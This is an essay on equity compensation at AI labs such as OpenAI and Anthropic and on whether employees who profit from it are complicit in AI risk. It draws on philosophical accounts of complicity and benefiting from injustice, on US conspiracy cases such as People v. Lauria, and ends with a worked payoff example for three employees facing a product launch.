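# Equity pay, benefit from risk and complicity among AI lab employees

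## How AI lab staff are paid in equity, and what complicity means

Frontier AI companies, or AI labs, develop the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Two of the largest are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both pay their staff partly in salary and partly in equity, meaning shares, options or similar units whose value follows the company's. Technology firms have long paid people this way, but the AI labs are unusual because many of the people who receive the equity think the product could be catastrophically dangerous. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, which studies how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. In September 2026 he put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

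An employee who owns shares in an AI company and fears what it is trying to build grows richer as the company gets closer to building it. Critics object that the employee is complicit in endangering everyone else, that the gain taints the employee or the money, or that it distorts the employee's judgment. These objections rest on different grounds, and one might apply to an employee when the others do not.

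### From grant to cash

Equity pay begins with a grant, in which the company promises an employee a number of options or shares on stated conditions. A stock option is a right to buy a share later at a preset exercise price. If the share is worth *P* and the exercise price is *K*, each option yields *P* − *K* before tax, or nothing if *P* stays below *K*. A restricted stock unit is a promise of a share, for which the employee pays nothing. Granted equity vests when it becomes the employee's own.

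Anthropic's chief financial officer, Krishna Rao, received 14 million options in 2024 at an exercise price of $1.30. A quarter vested after one year and the rest were to vest monthly over the next three, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* reported that the whole grant was worth roughly $1 billion, before exercise costs and taxes, at the price range Anthropic set before its stock market listing. The one-year wait, or cliff, is common at startups. OpenAI dropped it in December 2025 so that new staff earn equity from their first day, according to Walker's (2025) *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees*. Most of Anthropic's stock units require four years' service, and none vests until the company's listing documents take legal effect, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion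 In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus*.

While a company is private, no public market sets a price for its shares, so staff have to go by what investors last paid. They can turn shares into money mainly through a tender offer, an organised sale to investors at a set price. In December 2024 OpenAI arranged one with the Japanese investment group SoftBank at $210 a share. Fortune (2024) reported that SoftBank planned to buy up to $1.6 billion worth and that about 400 current and former employees stood to benefit. Only people who had received their units more than two years earlier could sell, according to the same report.

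A stock market listing gives the shares a public price, but insiders usually agree to a lock-up, a period after the listing in which they may not sell. The lock-up is meant to stop a rush of insider sales from depressing the price, as Financial Express' *Anthropic Stock Lock-Up Expiry* explains. Anthropic, which listed in November 2026 at $83 a share, lifted its lock-up in stages. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10 percent of their holdings on the first trading day and up to another 35 percent after the company published its 2026 results. All these stages matter to the moral question because they make much of an employee's wealth depend for years on what the company does next, even if the employee would rather sell.

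A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and employees used to receive profit participation units instead of ordinary shares. Raines's *OpenAI isn't selling equity* describes these units as a claim on future profits with no ownership of the company. They vested evenly over four years, and OpenAI valued them at the price investors had most recently paid to buy them from staff. Unsold units would be worth nothing if OpenAI never made a profit. The structure also capped returns. The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* reports that the first investors could make at most 100 times their money, but leaves unresolved how employee equity worked. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company with a legal duty to pursue a stated public purpose alongside profit. All stockholders now share proportionally in any rise in value, according to OpenAI's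 *Our structure*. The old units became common stock, and newer grants are often restricted stock units, according to Aspiriant's brochure for OpenAI staff, *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* (2026).

NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* estimates that Anthropic employees hold an average of nearly $44 million each, by multiplying the company's outstanding options and stock units by the $83 listing price and dividing by 5,300 employees. This mean is a poor guide to what a typical employee holds. Anthropic had only about 940 staff at the end of 2024, so at least four in five of the 5,300 joined later, when options were more expensive. A more useful estimate, from the research firm Sacra, is that about 2,800 current and former employees held at least $1 million in vested equity before tax. The Business Times reported this figure but could not verify it. Even if all 2,800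 still worked there, about 2,500 current employees would have less than $1 million vested, because their holdings are modest or have not yet vested.

### The wrong that complicity presupposes

Complicity is blameworthy involvement in a wrong committed mainly by someone else. At an AI lab, the main wrongdoer would be the company, or the people who direct it, and the employee would be the accomplice. Employees can therefore be complicit only if the company does something wrong.

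The possible wrong here is imposing a grave risk on people who have not agreed to it. Imposing a risk means exposing others to a chance of harm, whether or not the harm occurs, so it could be wrong even if no catastrophe follows. People impose risks on one another all the time, for instance by driving, and most of us think this is permissible because the risks are small, mutual and limited by law. Critics of the labs argue that AI risk meets none of these conditions. They say the feared harm is extinction or something close to it, the people exposed include everyone alive, and hardly any of them had a say.

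Many employees deny that this describes their company. Some think the risk is small. Others accept that it is grave but defend their work, arguing that someone will build the technology and that it is better to have a careful company at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. This defence is common at Anthropic. Nolan reported that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team there, wrote in a personal capacity that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its listing, gives its public purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

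The careful-lab argument is a stronger defence than "it would happen anyway". People who use that excuse admit the wrong but deny that they make a difference to it. According to the careful-lab argument, the company's presence lowers the risk everyone faces, so people would be worse off if it withdrew. If that is right, and if lowering the total risk justifies the part the company creates, then the company does no wrong for its employees to be complicit in.

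Both conditions are open to dispute. On the facts, a careful entrant might speed up the race it hopes to make safer. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus as showing that the company will not slow down unless the industry does, which would leave limited room for care. On the moral question, someone who thinks only consent can make a risk of this size acceptable will not accept a smaller risk as a substitute. Neither dispute is close to settled, and what follows assumes, for the sake of argument, that the company's conduct is wrong.

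### Contribution and participation

Philosophers have two main views of what turns involvement in a wrong into complicity (Donohue, 2024, *Silence as complicity and action as silence*). Some say it is causal contribution to the wrong, and others say it is intentional participation in it.

Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) bases complicity on contribution. Donohue classes their account under intention, but their own summary, *On complicity and compromise* (2017), defines complicity as a secondary contribution, causal or potentially causal, to a wrong that someone else commits. On this account, people who carry out a wrong together are more than complicit, since each is a co-principal with full responsibility. A person whose involvement has no causal effect on the wrong is less than complicit. Pardoning a wrong that lies wholly in the past may be an example.

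Their book also has a formula for how much blame an act of complicity deserves, other things aside. The blogger georgia15, in *Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin. On Complicity and Compromise (2013)*, transcribes it in a set of reading notes:

blame = *f*(badness of the principal wrong, responsibility for the contributory act, extent of the contribution, extent of shared purpose)

A person who knowingly contributes to a wrong is an accomplice even without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, though sharing it makes matters worse. The extent of a contribution depends partly on how essential it was. Reagle illustrates this with an assassination in *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*. A person who smuggles the rifle past security makes an essential contribution. A back-up sniper who never fires makes a potentially essential one, because the killing would have depended on that sniper if the first had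 failed. By this measure, a researcher whose method is indispensable to a lab contributes more than a colleague the lab could replace in a week.

Christopher Kutz's *Complicity* (2000) addresses cases like that of the replaceable colleague. Large groups do serious harm while each member can truthfully say "I made no difference" and "I had no control". According to Pauer-Studer's *Complicity and Conditions of Agency* (2018), Kutz holds that neither claim excuses them. In his view, people who intentionally do their part in a joint act are accountable for what the group does because of that intention, whatever difference they made. For example, if I bring the wine and you bring the cheese, each of us can say that we had a picnic.

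Kutz applies this to employees. In one example, an engineer designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. Kutz counts the engineer as a participant for continuing to work with the company, even though the engineer may dislike its ends. In another, Miriam, a pacifist in a university laboratory, uses Defense Department money to research a technology with likely military uses. She says "I only work in the lab". Kutz replies that her work makes sense only as part of the larger project, so she cannot claim to intend only her own part of it. A safety researcher at an AI company who claims to have no part in building the models is in a similar position if the company needs safety work to ship them. The comparison fails if the safety work would have the same purpose no matter who built the models.

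Pauer-Studer objects that Kutz relies too heavily on psychology, because some people deceive themselves so thoroughly that they feel no tension between what they do and how they describe it. She proposes asking whether an employee's account of the job as harmless is coherent, given the norms and aims that make up the institution and the role. Under this test, self-deception no longer lets an employee avoid complicity, but the focus is still on what the employee does within the organisation, as it was for Kutz.

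Neither account treats benefit as part of complicity. Lepora and Goodin's formula does not include the accomplice's profit, and Kutz's engineer would be just as accountable on half the salary. An unpaid volunteer can be complicit in a fraud, and a pensioner whose index fund holds shares in the fraudulent company can gain from it while having done little or nothing that would make them complicit on either account.

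### The work and the shares

An AI lab employee is connected to the company's conduct through both work and equity. According to georgia15's notes on Kutz's book, its opening examples of troubling connections include helping to design a car that the manufacturer knowingly sells with a defective fuel system and, separately, owning stock in a company that does business with a repressive state. Lab employees have both kinds of connection to the same company, so the two are easy to confuse.

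In practice, employees' gains from equity don't match their contributions to the models, because the gains depend heavily on when they joined and the contributions depend on their jobs. The Business Times reported that in May 2024 Anthropic advertised for an administrative assistant to manage calendars and expense claims, and told applicants that equity would be "a major component of the total compensation". The head of a share-trading marketplace told the same reporters that early staff in very junior roles should do better from the listing than senior people who joined just before it. Giving away every share doesn't change how much a researcher has contributed to the models, and a researcher who left years ago but kept their shares now profits from other people's work.

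The separation is not perfect, because staff who accept shares in place of cash leave the company more money for computers and hiring. Fortune (2026) reported that stock-based pay at OpenAI averages $1.5 million per employee and comes to about 46 percent of annual revenue. The company could hardly have paid such sums in cash. But accepting shares is a causal contribution like any other, and a small one for any single employee. It counts against a person because it helps the company, so it would count just as much if the shares later became worthless.

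### What benefit could add

On the benefit view, a person who benefits from a wrong can owe its victims something for that reason alone, without having contributed to the wrong or intended it. Benefiting would not make the person an accomplice in Lepora and Goodin's sense, because a gain that comes after the wrong does not contribute to it. But the person might have a duty to compensate the victims or give up the money, even without being to blame.

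A gain might instead be evidence of intent, since a stake that pays off only if a venture succeeds is some reason to think its holder wants it to succeed. That would bear on shared purpose in Lepora and Goodin's formula and on participation in Kutz's account. But when a company gives equity to nearly everyone, including people who joined to make its systems safer, holding it is little evidence of what any one of them wants. An employee can also want the company to prosper without wanting it to take the risk.

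The money might instead do harm earlier, by causing bad judgment or silence. A conflict of interest exists when a secondary interest, such as money, could improperly influence a judgment that a person owes to others. Anthropic's leaders appear to take this possibility seriously. *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires* (Fore, 2026) reports that the company's interviewers ask candidates how they would feel if it gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock fell to zero. One candidate admitted answering that this would not make them happy. An employee with millions at stake may underrate a danger, or see it clearly and keep quiet, and OpenAI's exit agreements of 2024 directly tied equity to silence. Donohue argues that silence can amount to complicity when a person had a duty to speak up and so influence what others decide. In that case the employee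 would be at fault for staying silent, and the shares would help explain why they did.

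## The recipient of embezzled money: does benefit alone make anyone guilty?

We can test whether benefiting from a wrong can make someone guilty by imagining a person with no other connection to it. Parr (2016) describes such a case, called Embezzlement, in *The Moral Taintedness of Benefiting from Injustice*. Wrongdoer takes money from Victim's bank account and transfers it to Recipient's. Recipient knows nothing about the theft and buys a circus ticket with the money. Wrongdoer then disappears, so Victim can't get anything back from them.

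Recipient is not complicit on either of the main accounts, because she did nothing to cause the theft and took no part in Wrongdoer's plan. Still, it would seem callous of her to enjoy the circus and leave Victim with the whole loss. Philosophers who hold the benefit view think she owes Victim something, even though she is not to blame for the theft.

### What the recipient owes

In *On Benefiting from Injustice*, the philosopher Daniel Butt (2007) begins with the most familiar sources of obligation. If I promise to trim your hedge, I have to trim it, and if I wrong you, I have to put things right. Recipient has neither made a promise nor wronged anyone, so any duty she had would need another source.

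Butt's main example, which Unterreiner quotes at length in *The Paradox of the Benefiting Samaritan*, is set on an island. Four people farm separate plots, and each needs 200 kilos of a root crop a year to live. A works from dawn to dusk and grows 700 kilos, while B, C and D do the minimum and grow 200 each. D then secretly diverts the island's underground river, hoping to water her own plot at the expense of B and C, but she botches it and the water goes to B, who harvests 400 kilos. C and D harvest nothing, and D kills herself. C will die unless A or B hands over 200 kilos.

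If the duty fell on whoever could most easily bear it, A would compensate C, since she would still have 500 kilos left. Butt thinks B should do it, which would leave B with the 200 kilos she would have had if D had left the river alone. Butt distinguishes B from A because B's surplus and C's ruin came from the same wrongful act.

Butt also argues, as Parr explains, that sincerely condemning an injustice requires being willing to help undo its effects, because taking morality seriously means being averse to injustice and its lasting effects, as well as not committing it. So if Recipient condemns the theft but refuses to help Victim because she has profited from it, her refusal undermines her condemnation. Butt calls this a conceptual error. Parr prefers to treat it as a moral one, since a person could say "that was a terrible theft, and I'm keeping the ticket" without contradicting herself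 and still be acting badly.

This argument shows that profiting is a poor excuse for refusing to help. It doesn't show that profiting creates the duty, because A should be averse to injustice too. To fill the gap, Butt relies on the idea that certain connections to an injustice determine who should repair it when the wrongdoer can't or won't, and he counts benefit as one of these connections.

The duty has limits. Wrongdoer owes Victim first, and Recipient owes only what Wrongdoer fails to pay. If *b* is what the benefit is worth to Recipient and *c* is the compensation Victim still needs, she owes at most

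min(*b*, *c*)

Suppose Victim lost $100 and the ticket is worth $60 to Recipient. Recipient owes Victim up to $60. If Wrongdoer then sends Victim $70, Recipient owes up to $30, and if he sends the full $100, she owes nothing.

In 2005 the philosopher Norbert Anwander distinguished contributing to an injustice from benefiting from it, as two possible grounds for duties to its victims. A thief who gives away everything he steals contributes to an injustice without benefiting from it, whereas Recipient only benefits. Later philosophers disagree about how much weight Anwander gave to benefit. Parr lists him among the defenders of a duty based on it. Barry and Wiens (2014), in *Benefiting from Wrongdoing and Sustaining Wrongful Harm*, count him among the sceptics, who explain cases like this one by restitution, the duty to return what belongs to someone else. On the sceptics' view, Recipient owes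 Victim because she has Victim's money, and she would owe it even if the wind had blown it through her window.

### A debt without blame

Recipient owes Victim money, but this does not make her guilty. Guilt depends on what a person did, and Recipient received the money without choosing to or knowing where it came from, so she has done nothing to be blamed for. Her debt depends only on who has lost and who has gained, and it never exceeds her gain. Wrongdoer, by contrast, would owe Victim the full loss and an apology even if he had burned the money.

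Innocent beneficiaries and wrongdoers also differ in what they owe the victim once someone else has compensated him. In one of Barry and Wiens's cases, Bill steals John's car, sells it and gives the proceeds to Susan, who knows nothing about the theft. John later finds Bill and gets full compensation from him. Susan now owes John nothing, although she still has the money. She would also owe him nothing if the government had compensated him, though she might then owe the government. Bill could still have a duty to John after a government payout, because he wronged John.

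Recipient could become guilty later. If Victim proves that the money was stolen and Recipient keeps it anyway, she breaks a duty and deserves blame. A conference abstract, *What do the Innocent Beneficiaries of Wrongdoing Owe?*, describes a stronger intuition, that keeping a tainted benefit implicates the holder in the original wrong. This seems too strong, because Recipient would be guilty of keeping Victim's money but not of embezzling it. The question in the title of Katerina Psaroudaki's *Is It Wrong to Benefit from Injustice?* (2024) is therefore separate from whether a beneficiary owes anything.

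How much a beneficiary owes also depends on what they knew. Suppose you have saved $2,000 to repave your driveway. Your neighbour's enemy swaps your house numbers, so the contractor your neighbour has paid paves your driveway by mistake. You read in a note that the work was a gift from a friend, so you spend your savings on a holiday. Barry and Wiens think you still owe your neighbour something, but perhaps only what you would have paid for the holiday if you had already spent the $2,000 on the driveway. The law calls this defence a change of position. Barry and Wiens deny it to anyone who suspected that something was wrong with the gift. An employee who thinks their company is endangering the public could not use it either, even if they had made plans that depended on their shares.

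### Why owe this victim more than anyone else?

Luck egalitarians think it is unjust for some people to be worse off than others through luck they did not choose. Carl Knight's *Benefiting from Injustice and Brute Luck* (2013) points out that this belief explains the standard cases just as well as the benefit view does. B should help C because B was lucky and C was unlucky, and this explanation doesn't depend on where B's luck came from.

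To separate the two views, Knight adds a person called Unfortunate, who is as badly off as Victim but through natural bad luck. Say Victim and Unfortunate each live on $10,000 a year, and Beneficiary gains $10,000 a year from the injustice to Victim. On Knight's account of the benefit view, Beneficiary should give the whole gain to Victim, who would then have $20,000 while Unfortunate stayed at $10,000. Knight thinks it would be fairer for Victim and Unfortunate to have $15,000 each.

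Parr raises a similar problem with a case of theft. Wrongdoer steals equal sums from two people, gives one victim's money to Recipient and spends the other's on wine. If Recipient must repay the first victim before helping the second, the second does worse merely because Wrongdoer spent her money instead of giving it to Recipient. *Benefiting from Injustice and the Common-Source Problem* (Duus-Otterström, 2017) calls this difficulty the common-source problem, which is to explain why it should matter that a gain and a loss have the same source.

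The first of his two answers depends on the wrongdoer's plan. Suppose Ada steals $100 from Bob because she dislikes him, and gives it to Clare, Bob's least favourite person, to annoy him further. If Clare gives the money to some other theft victim, Ada has still succeeded in making Bob poorer. Clare can defeat the whole plan only by repaying Bob. But this answer works only when the wrongdoer wanted that particular victim to lose, and Barry and Wiens doubt that intentions matter so much. In 1993 a man stabbed the tennis player Monica Seles so that Steffi Graf could regain the top ranking. It seems implausible that Graf owed Seles more than the other players who gained from Seles's absence did, just because the attacker meant to help Graf.

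Duus-Otterström's other answer, which he calls weak restitution, is more convincing because it applies whatever the wrongdoer's motive was. Polly bribes a hiring committee to reject Adam, the best candidate, and the job goes to Sam, who would otherwise have taken one paying 20 percent less. Adam never owned Sam's salary, but he would have had the extra income if nobody had wronged him. That gives Sam a reason to pass it on to Adam rather than to someone cheated out of a different job. Duus-Otterström claims only that this reason exists. It may be so weak that it matters only as a tie-breaker, so Sam could still give the money to a starving stranger instead.

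The objection also relies on an intuition about fairness that ordinary people may not share. In four online experiments published in 2016, participants in the United States, recruited through the paid-task website MTurk, divided money among three people in a case modelled on Knight's. Walter has received $10,000 from an injustice he had nothing to do with. John was its victim, and Hugh is as badly off as John, but through bad luck. On average, participants gave John $4,591 and Hugh $2,384. About 64 percent gave John more than Hugh, while 28 percent gave some of the money away without favouring John. In the second experiment, Hugh was the victim of an unrelated injustice, and the averages were $4,902 for John and $2,299 for Hugh.

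The other two experiments tested whether the debt ends when a third party fully compensates everyone who lost out. John still received about $3,155 on average, roughly twice as much as another victim or an unlucky person, but only half the participants favoured him. When the description added that the compensated people no longer minded what had happened, 32 percent favoured him and 51 percent did not, but the difference was not statistically significant.

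These results weaken Knight's appeal to intuition, though they can't settle who is right. The samples were small, with about 47 people in the first experiment, judging by its percentages. Some participants may have assumed that the money had belonged to John. The experimenters thought this unlikely to explain the result, since only three people in the first experiment gave John all of it. Participants don't seem to have been punishing Walter either, since they let him keep a sizeable share.

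### Benefits that keep a harm going

If every gain that follows from a wrong created a debt, there would be far too many debts. In one of Barry and Wiens's cases, Bill flees a terrorist bombing and takes shelter in a café, where he meets Susan, and they later build a lucrative business together. They would never have met without the bombing, but it would be odd to say that they owe its victims a share of the profits. In a later defence of his view, *‘A Doctrine Quite New and Altogether Untenable’* (2014), Butt accepts that its supporters have to explain which benefits create duties and which do not.

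Barry and Wiens propose that innocent beneficiaries owe the victims something as beneficiaries if and only if receiving and keeping the benefit sustains wrongful harm. This can happen when they hold something, or its value, to which the victim has an unresolved claim. Recipient does, and so arguably does B, whose extra crop grew from C's water. It can also happen when an unfair practice gives them an advantage and they gain from it materially. For example, if the senior members of a law firm make it harder for women to win promotion, the men who rise through the system owe the women something until the firm compensates them and reforms, even though no particular woman can claim a particular man's job.

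On this account, benefit triggers the duty, but the duty rests on a kind of contribution, so Anwander's two grounds become one. Thomas Pogge, who writes on global poverty, had already offered a case against this view. Shoppers in rich countries buy cheap clothes made by underpaid workers in dangerous factories. They seem to owe the workers something for this gain, whether or not they contributed to the low wages. Barry and Wiens reply that shoppers sustain the harm if they keep the gain without compensating the workers or pressing for reform.

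That reply stretches the idea of sustaining a harm. Keeping a cheap shirt does nothing to hold wages down. At most it leaves a debt unpaid, and whether there is a debt was the point in dispute. Butt's defenders can fairly say that benefit still partly explains any such debt. Nobody in this debate thinks Recipient is guilty of the theft.

### People who profit from fighting a wrong

Some of the people who gain most from a wrong are its opponents. Unterreiner cites the film *Thank You for Smoking*, in which a tobacco lobbyist accuses Ron Goode, an anti-smoking campaigner, of wanting a teenage cancer patient to die because the death would raise his budget. The charge is absurd, but Goode's job does depend on the harm tobacco does. News organisations that oppose an unjust president may likewise gain subscribers because of him.

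These cases are a problem for anyone who thinks that choosing to benefit from a wrong is itself wrong. Unterreiner attributes such a view to the philosopher Avia Pasternak, who argues that voluntary beneficiaries can owe victims more than they gained. Goode chose his job, yet it would be strange to fine him for it. Unterreiner's solution is to look at people's reasons. He imagines a second Goode who celebrates each rise in teenage deaths in his diary because it will bring in donations and pay for a holiday in Cancun. This Goode does the same work for the same salary, but Unterreiner thinks he acts wrongly because he uses the injustice mainly to enrich himself.

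The obvious objection is that what the second Goode writes in his diary does not make cancer patients worse off, so it is hard to see why he would owe them more. Unterreiner can answer that bad intentions sometimes affect what people owe. If I injure you slightly to save you from a worse attack, I may owe you nothing, but if I do it out of spite, I may well owe you compensation. Someone who holds the benefit view could also accept that the second Goode is blameworthy but deny that he owes more. By Barry and Wiens's test, neither Goode owes the patients anything for his salary, since they have no claim to it and his keeping it does not sustain their illness. In *Intending to benefit from wrongdoing*, Pasternak and Goodin (2016) argue that even people who can't avoid a benefit do wrong if they intend in certain ways to profit. *People v. Lauria* addresses when a financial stake is evidence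 of such an intention.

A safety researcher at an AI lab resembles Goode, because the researcher's job would not exist if the technology were harmless. But the researcher works for the company developing the technology, while Goode doesn't work for the tobacco company.

### From the recipient to the employee

An AI lab employee differs from Recipient in three ways: the employee chose the benefit, the employee works for the company that provides it, and the harm may never happen. Changing Embezzlement one feature at a time to match the employee's situation shows how each difference affects guilt.

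If Wrongdoer tells Recipient about the theft in advance and she takes the money anyway, she is no longer innocent. Barry and Wiens apply the same reasoning to a man at the law firm who learns, just as he is offered a promotion, that the process was rigged against women. They think he should turn the promotion down even if doing so harms his career, and even if he is sure that another man will get the job instead. If they are right, "someone else would have taken the shares" is a weak excuse. But Goode also knew where his salary came from and chose to take it. Choosing to accept a benefit makes people answerable for accepting it, but they are guilty only if accepting it was wrong for some other reason.

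Now suppose that Recipient works in Wrongdoer's office and knowingly keeps the false accounts that hide the theft. She is an accomplice, whether or not Wrongdoer pays her. An AI lab employee's work could likewise make them complicit if the lab is doing wrong and they know or should know what they are contributing to. Their moral responsibility would then come mainly from working for the lab, though their shares may also leave them with a debt.

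The possibility that no harm will occur weakens the case for a debt much more than the case for guilt. The benefit view is about repairing losses, and so far there may be none to repair, whereas the alleged wrong is imposing the risk.

### What a person owes before anyone is hurt

In Butt's terms, *c* is zero until someone needs compensation, so min(*b*, *c*) is zero however large *b* is. An employee with $10 million in shares and one with $10,000 both owe nothing yet. If an AI system later injured identifiable people, those who had profited could owe them compensation, which is a reason not to spend everything in the meantime. In the case that worries critics most, though, nobody would be left to compensate. In a similar case from Unterreiner, a regime kills every member of an ethnic group and gives other people gold made from the victims' belongings. It seems wrong for the recipients to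 spend the gold on a swimming pool, but a duty to compensate the victims cannot explain why.

Parr would say that some gains are tainted, and that this can be a reason to give them up even when the victim needs nothing more. The cases of Daniel Kokotajlo and Jacob Coxon, who put their equity at risk when they left AI labs, are a better test of that idea than Recipient.

Another possibility is that the victims already exist. Barry and Wiens count the violation of a right as wrongful harm even if it leaves the person no worse off. If everyone has a right not to face a grave risk without consenting to it, which is disputed, then a lab that imposes such a risk is already wronging everyone alive. An employee whose shares are valuable because the lab imposes that risk would be in much the same position as the men promoted at the law firm.

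Even if they do, cash would be a poor remedy. A holding of $44 million, close to the estimated average at Anthropic, comes to about half a cent for each person in the world. It is also unclear how much Anthropic employees who have pledged donations should give up, and to whom. But Barry and Wiens also allow a beneficiary to respond by working to reform the practice. An employee can start doing that before anyone is hurt, for instance by pressing the company to reduce the risk or to give the public a say in it. Many safety researchers would reply that they joined to do this. The strength of that reply depends on whether their work lowers the risk or mainly helps the company keep taking it.

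## People v. Lauria: when a financial stake shows intent

Louis Lauria ran a telephone answering service in California and knew that some of his customers were prostitutes. In 1965 police arrested him and three of them, and prosecutors charged all four with conspiracy to commit prostitution. Lauria had knowingly done business with people who were breaking the law, unlike someone who innocently receives embezzled money. In *People v. Lauria* (1967), the California Court of Appeal considered whether this made him part of the crime, and how a financial interest can help show that a supplier wants a crime to succeed.

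### Knowing about a crime and intending it

Police sent an officer, Stella Weeks, to sign up for Lauria's answering service. She hinted heavily that she was a prostitute hiding her work from the police, and the office manager told her the service was "about as safe as you can get". When she complained that missed calls had cost her two clients, Lauria defended his service and said that "his business was taking messages". After his arrest he protested that a rival firm had 60 to 70 prostitutes on its books while he had only nine or ten. His firm didn't volunteer their names to the police. "As long as they pay their bills we tolerate them," he said. He also admitted that he knew one of the three women, Terry, was a prostitute because he had been her client.

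The trial judge threw out the charges, and the California Court of Appeal agreed. Lauria knew what some customers used his service for. But a conspiracy is an agreement, spoken or unspoken, to commit a crime, so the prosecutors also had to show that he intended to further the prostitution. They had no direct evidence of this, such as advice from Lauria on how to run the trade. They did have direct evidence in a companion case, *People v. Roy*. Theresa Roy had put Weeks in touch with another woman, and the two agreed to share their profits.

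Without direct evidence of intent, a court has to infer it from the circumstances of the sale, such as the supplier's stake in the venture. In 1957, for example, an English court upheld the conviction of a man who charged a prostitute a grossly inflated rent of £3 a night to use his room from 9 p.m. to 2 a.m. A court can also infer intent when the goods have no honest use, like marked cards, or when the supplier sells far more than lawful customers could need or does most of its business with criminals. The California judges thought each of these facts gave a supplier a "special interest" in the crime, but they found none of them in Lauria's case. He charged ordinary prices, answering services also had lawful customers such as nurses and photographic models, and prosecutors had not shown that he did an unusual amount of business with prostitutes.

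The judges treated serious crimes differently. They thought that an answering service might be guilty just because it knew it was taking messages for kidnappers collecting a ransom, and that a seller of gasoline would be guilty just because he knew the buyer was a terrorist making Molotov cocktails. They didn't have to decide which other crimes this rule covered, because prostitution was a misdemeanour, or minor crime.

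The judges made this exception because they thought people have a stronger duty to dissociate themselves from grave crimes than from petty ones. What the supplier wants matters little here, since the gasoline seller may be as indifferent to the attack as Lauria was to his customers' trade. If AI labs are doing something as bad as their critics allege, similar reasoning would count against anyone who knowingly helps them, whatever their pay. But Lauria admitted knowing about the crime, whereas AI lab employees disagree about how large the risk is and whether imposing it is wrong.

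### Where the stake test came from

The test goes back to Judge Learned Hand's opinion in *United States v. Peoni* (1938), a case in the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York. Peoni had sold counterfeit notes to Regno, who sold them to Dorsey. Police caught Dorsey trying to pass them. Prosecutors argued that Peoni was an accessory to Dorsey's possession of the notes because he knew that Regno would probably resell them.

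Hand accepted that this would be enough in a civil case, so an innocent person who took the notes from Dorsey could sue Peoni for the loss, but he didn't think it was enough for criminal guilt. An accomplice to a crime has to "participate in it as in something that he wishes to bring about", and Peoni, having sold his notes, had no interest in who held them next. The U.S. Supreme Court later repeated Hand's wording in *Nye & Nissen v. United States* (1949).

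Fourteen months later Hand applied the same idea to people who supplied illegal distillers. The Second Circuit's *United States v. Falcone* (1940) concerned about 22 stills around Utica, New York. Joseph Falcone had sold 8,600 hundred-pound bags of sugar to grocers in about six months, and some of the bags turned up at the stills. Hand assumed that Falcone knew where the sugar was going but overturned his conviction. For a conviction, Hand required that a supplier "promote their venture himself, make it his own, have a stake in its outcome", as quoted in Lexplug's case summary, *United States v. Falcone*.

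Other federal appeals courts had treated knowledge as enough. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Hand's result without settling that disagreement. It found that the suppliers could not have joined the conspiracy because they didn't know the distillers were conspiring with one another.

In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order drug wholesaler that had sold morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average physician needed at most 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, but by late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain tablets a month. Direct Sales offered bulk discounts on narcotics and kept promoting them after a federal agency warned that convicted doctors were using the company as a source.

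The justices said that a stake in the venture "may not be essential" to conspiracy but was relevant to it. Direct Sales had such a stake because it made profits that it knew could come only from encouraging Tate's illegal business. The justices also said that a seller who knew about a buyer's crime might keep selling to him for some time without becoming a conspirator, as long as the seller didn't encourage him to buy.

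### Flat prices and shares of the proceeds

These cases suggest a moral argument about pay. Suppose a grocer sells a distiller $500 worth of sugar for cash. If the police then raid the still, the grocer keeps his $500. If he had instead agreed to take 10 percent of the liquor sales, he could lose everything he hoped to earn, so he would have a reason to want the still to succeed, and perhaps to warn the distiller about the police. On this argument, an employee with shares, unlike one on a salary, resembles the grocer who takes a percentage.

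The contrast is less sharp in practice, because a cash seller also wants customers to come back. One of the Utica suppliers, Alberico, bought over half a million pounds of sugar in the first three months of 1937. His trade collapsed after the April raids and recovered when the stills restarted in September. His income depended on the distillers, yet Hand didn't treat him as a conspirator. Alberico had refused one distiller credit, telling him "your business is too risky". A loan would have given Alberico a more direct stake in whether the distiller's business survived.

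Direct Sales, however, took no share of Tate's proceeds. It charged him less than $2 per hundred tablets, which he resold for $4 to $8. Its profits were incriminating because they came from an illegal trade it was helping to expand. So the form of payment is only a clue to intent. It matters more whether the supplier can gain without the crime, and what it does to increase the gain.

This legal test is a limited guide to moral judgment. Hand was wary of prosecutors using conspiracy charges as a dragnet, and he thought the Utica suppliers might have been morally obliged to refuse the sales. An AI employee who would not be guilty of conspiracy under his test could still be doing something wrong.

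### Three employees and one launch

Three hypothetical employees do the same work testing a new AI model. One receives only a salary. Another also has $5 million in shares, and the third will receive a $100,000 bonus on top of a salary if the model launches by the end of June. In May they find a fault that would take three months to fix.

Suppose the delay would lower the share price by 2 percent, while launching with the fault might cause an accident that lowers it by 40 percent. Ignoring salary, which is the same for all three, their gains and losses would be:

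| What happens | Salary only | $5 million in shares | Launch bonus |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| June launch, no accident | $0 | $0 | +$100,000 |
| Three-month delay, fault fixed | $0 | −$100,000 | $0 |
| June launch, then an accident | $0 | −$2 million | +$100,000 |

The employee with the bonus does better financially from a June launch, however likely an accident is. The shareholder does better only if the probability of an accident, *p*, is below 5 percent, because launching in June costs them $2 million × *p* on average and waiting costs them $100,000. The salaried employee has no direct financial reason to prefer either course, though like Alberico they may worry about future business.

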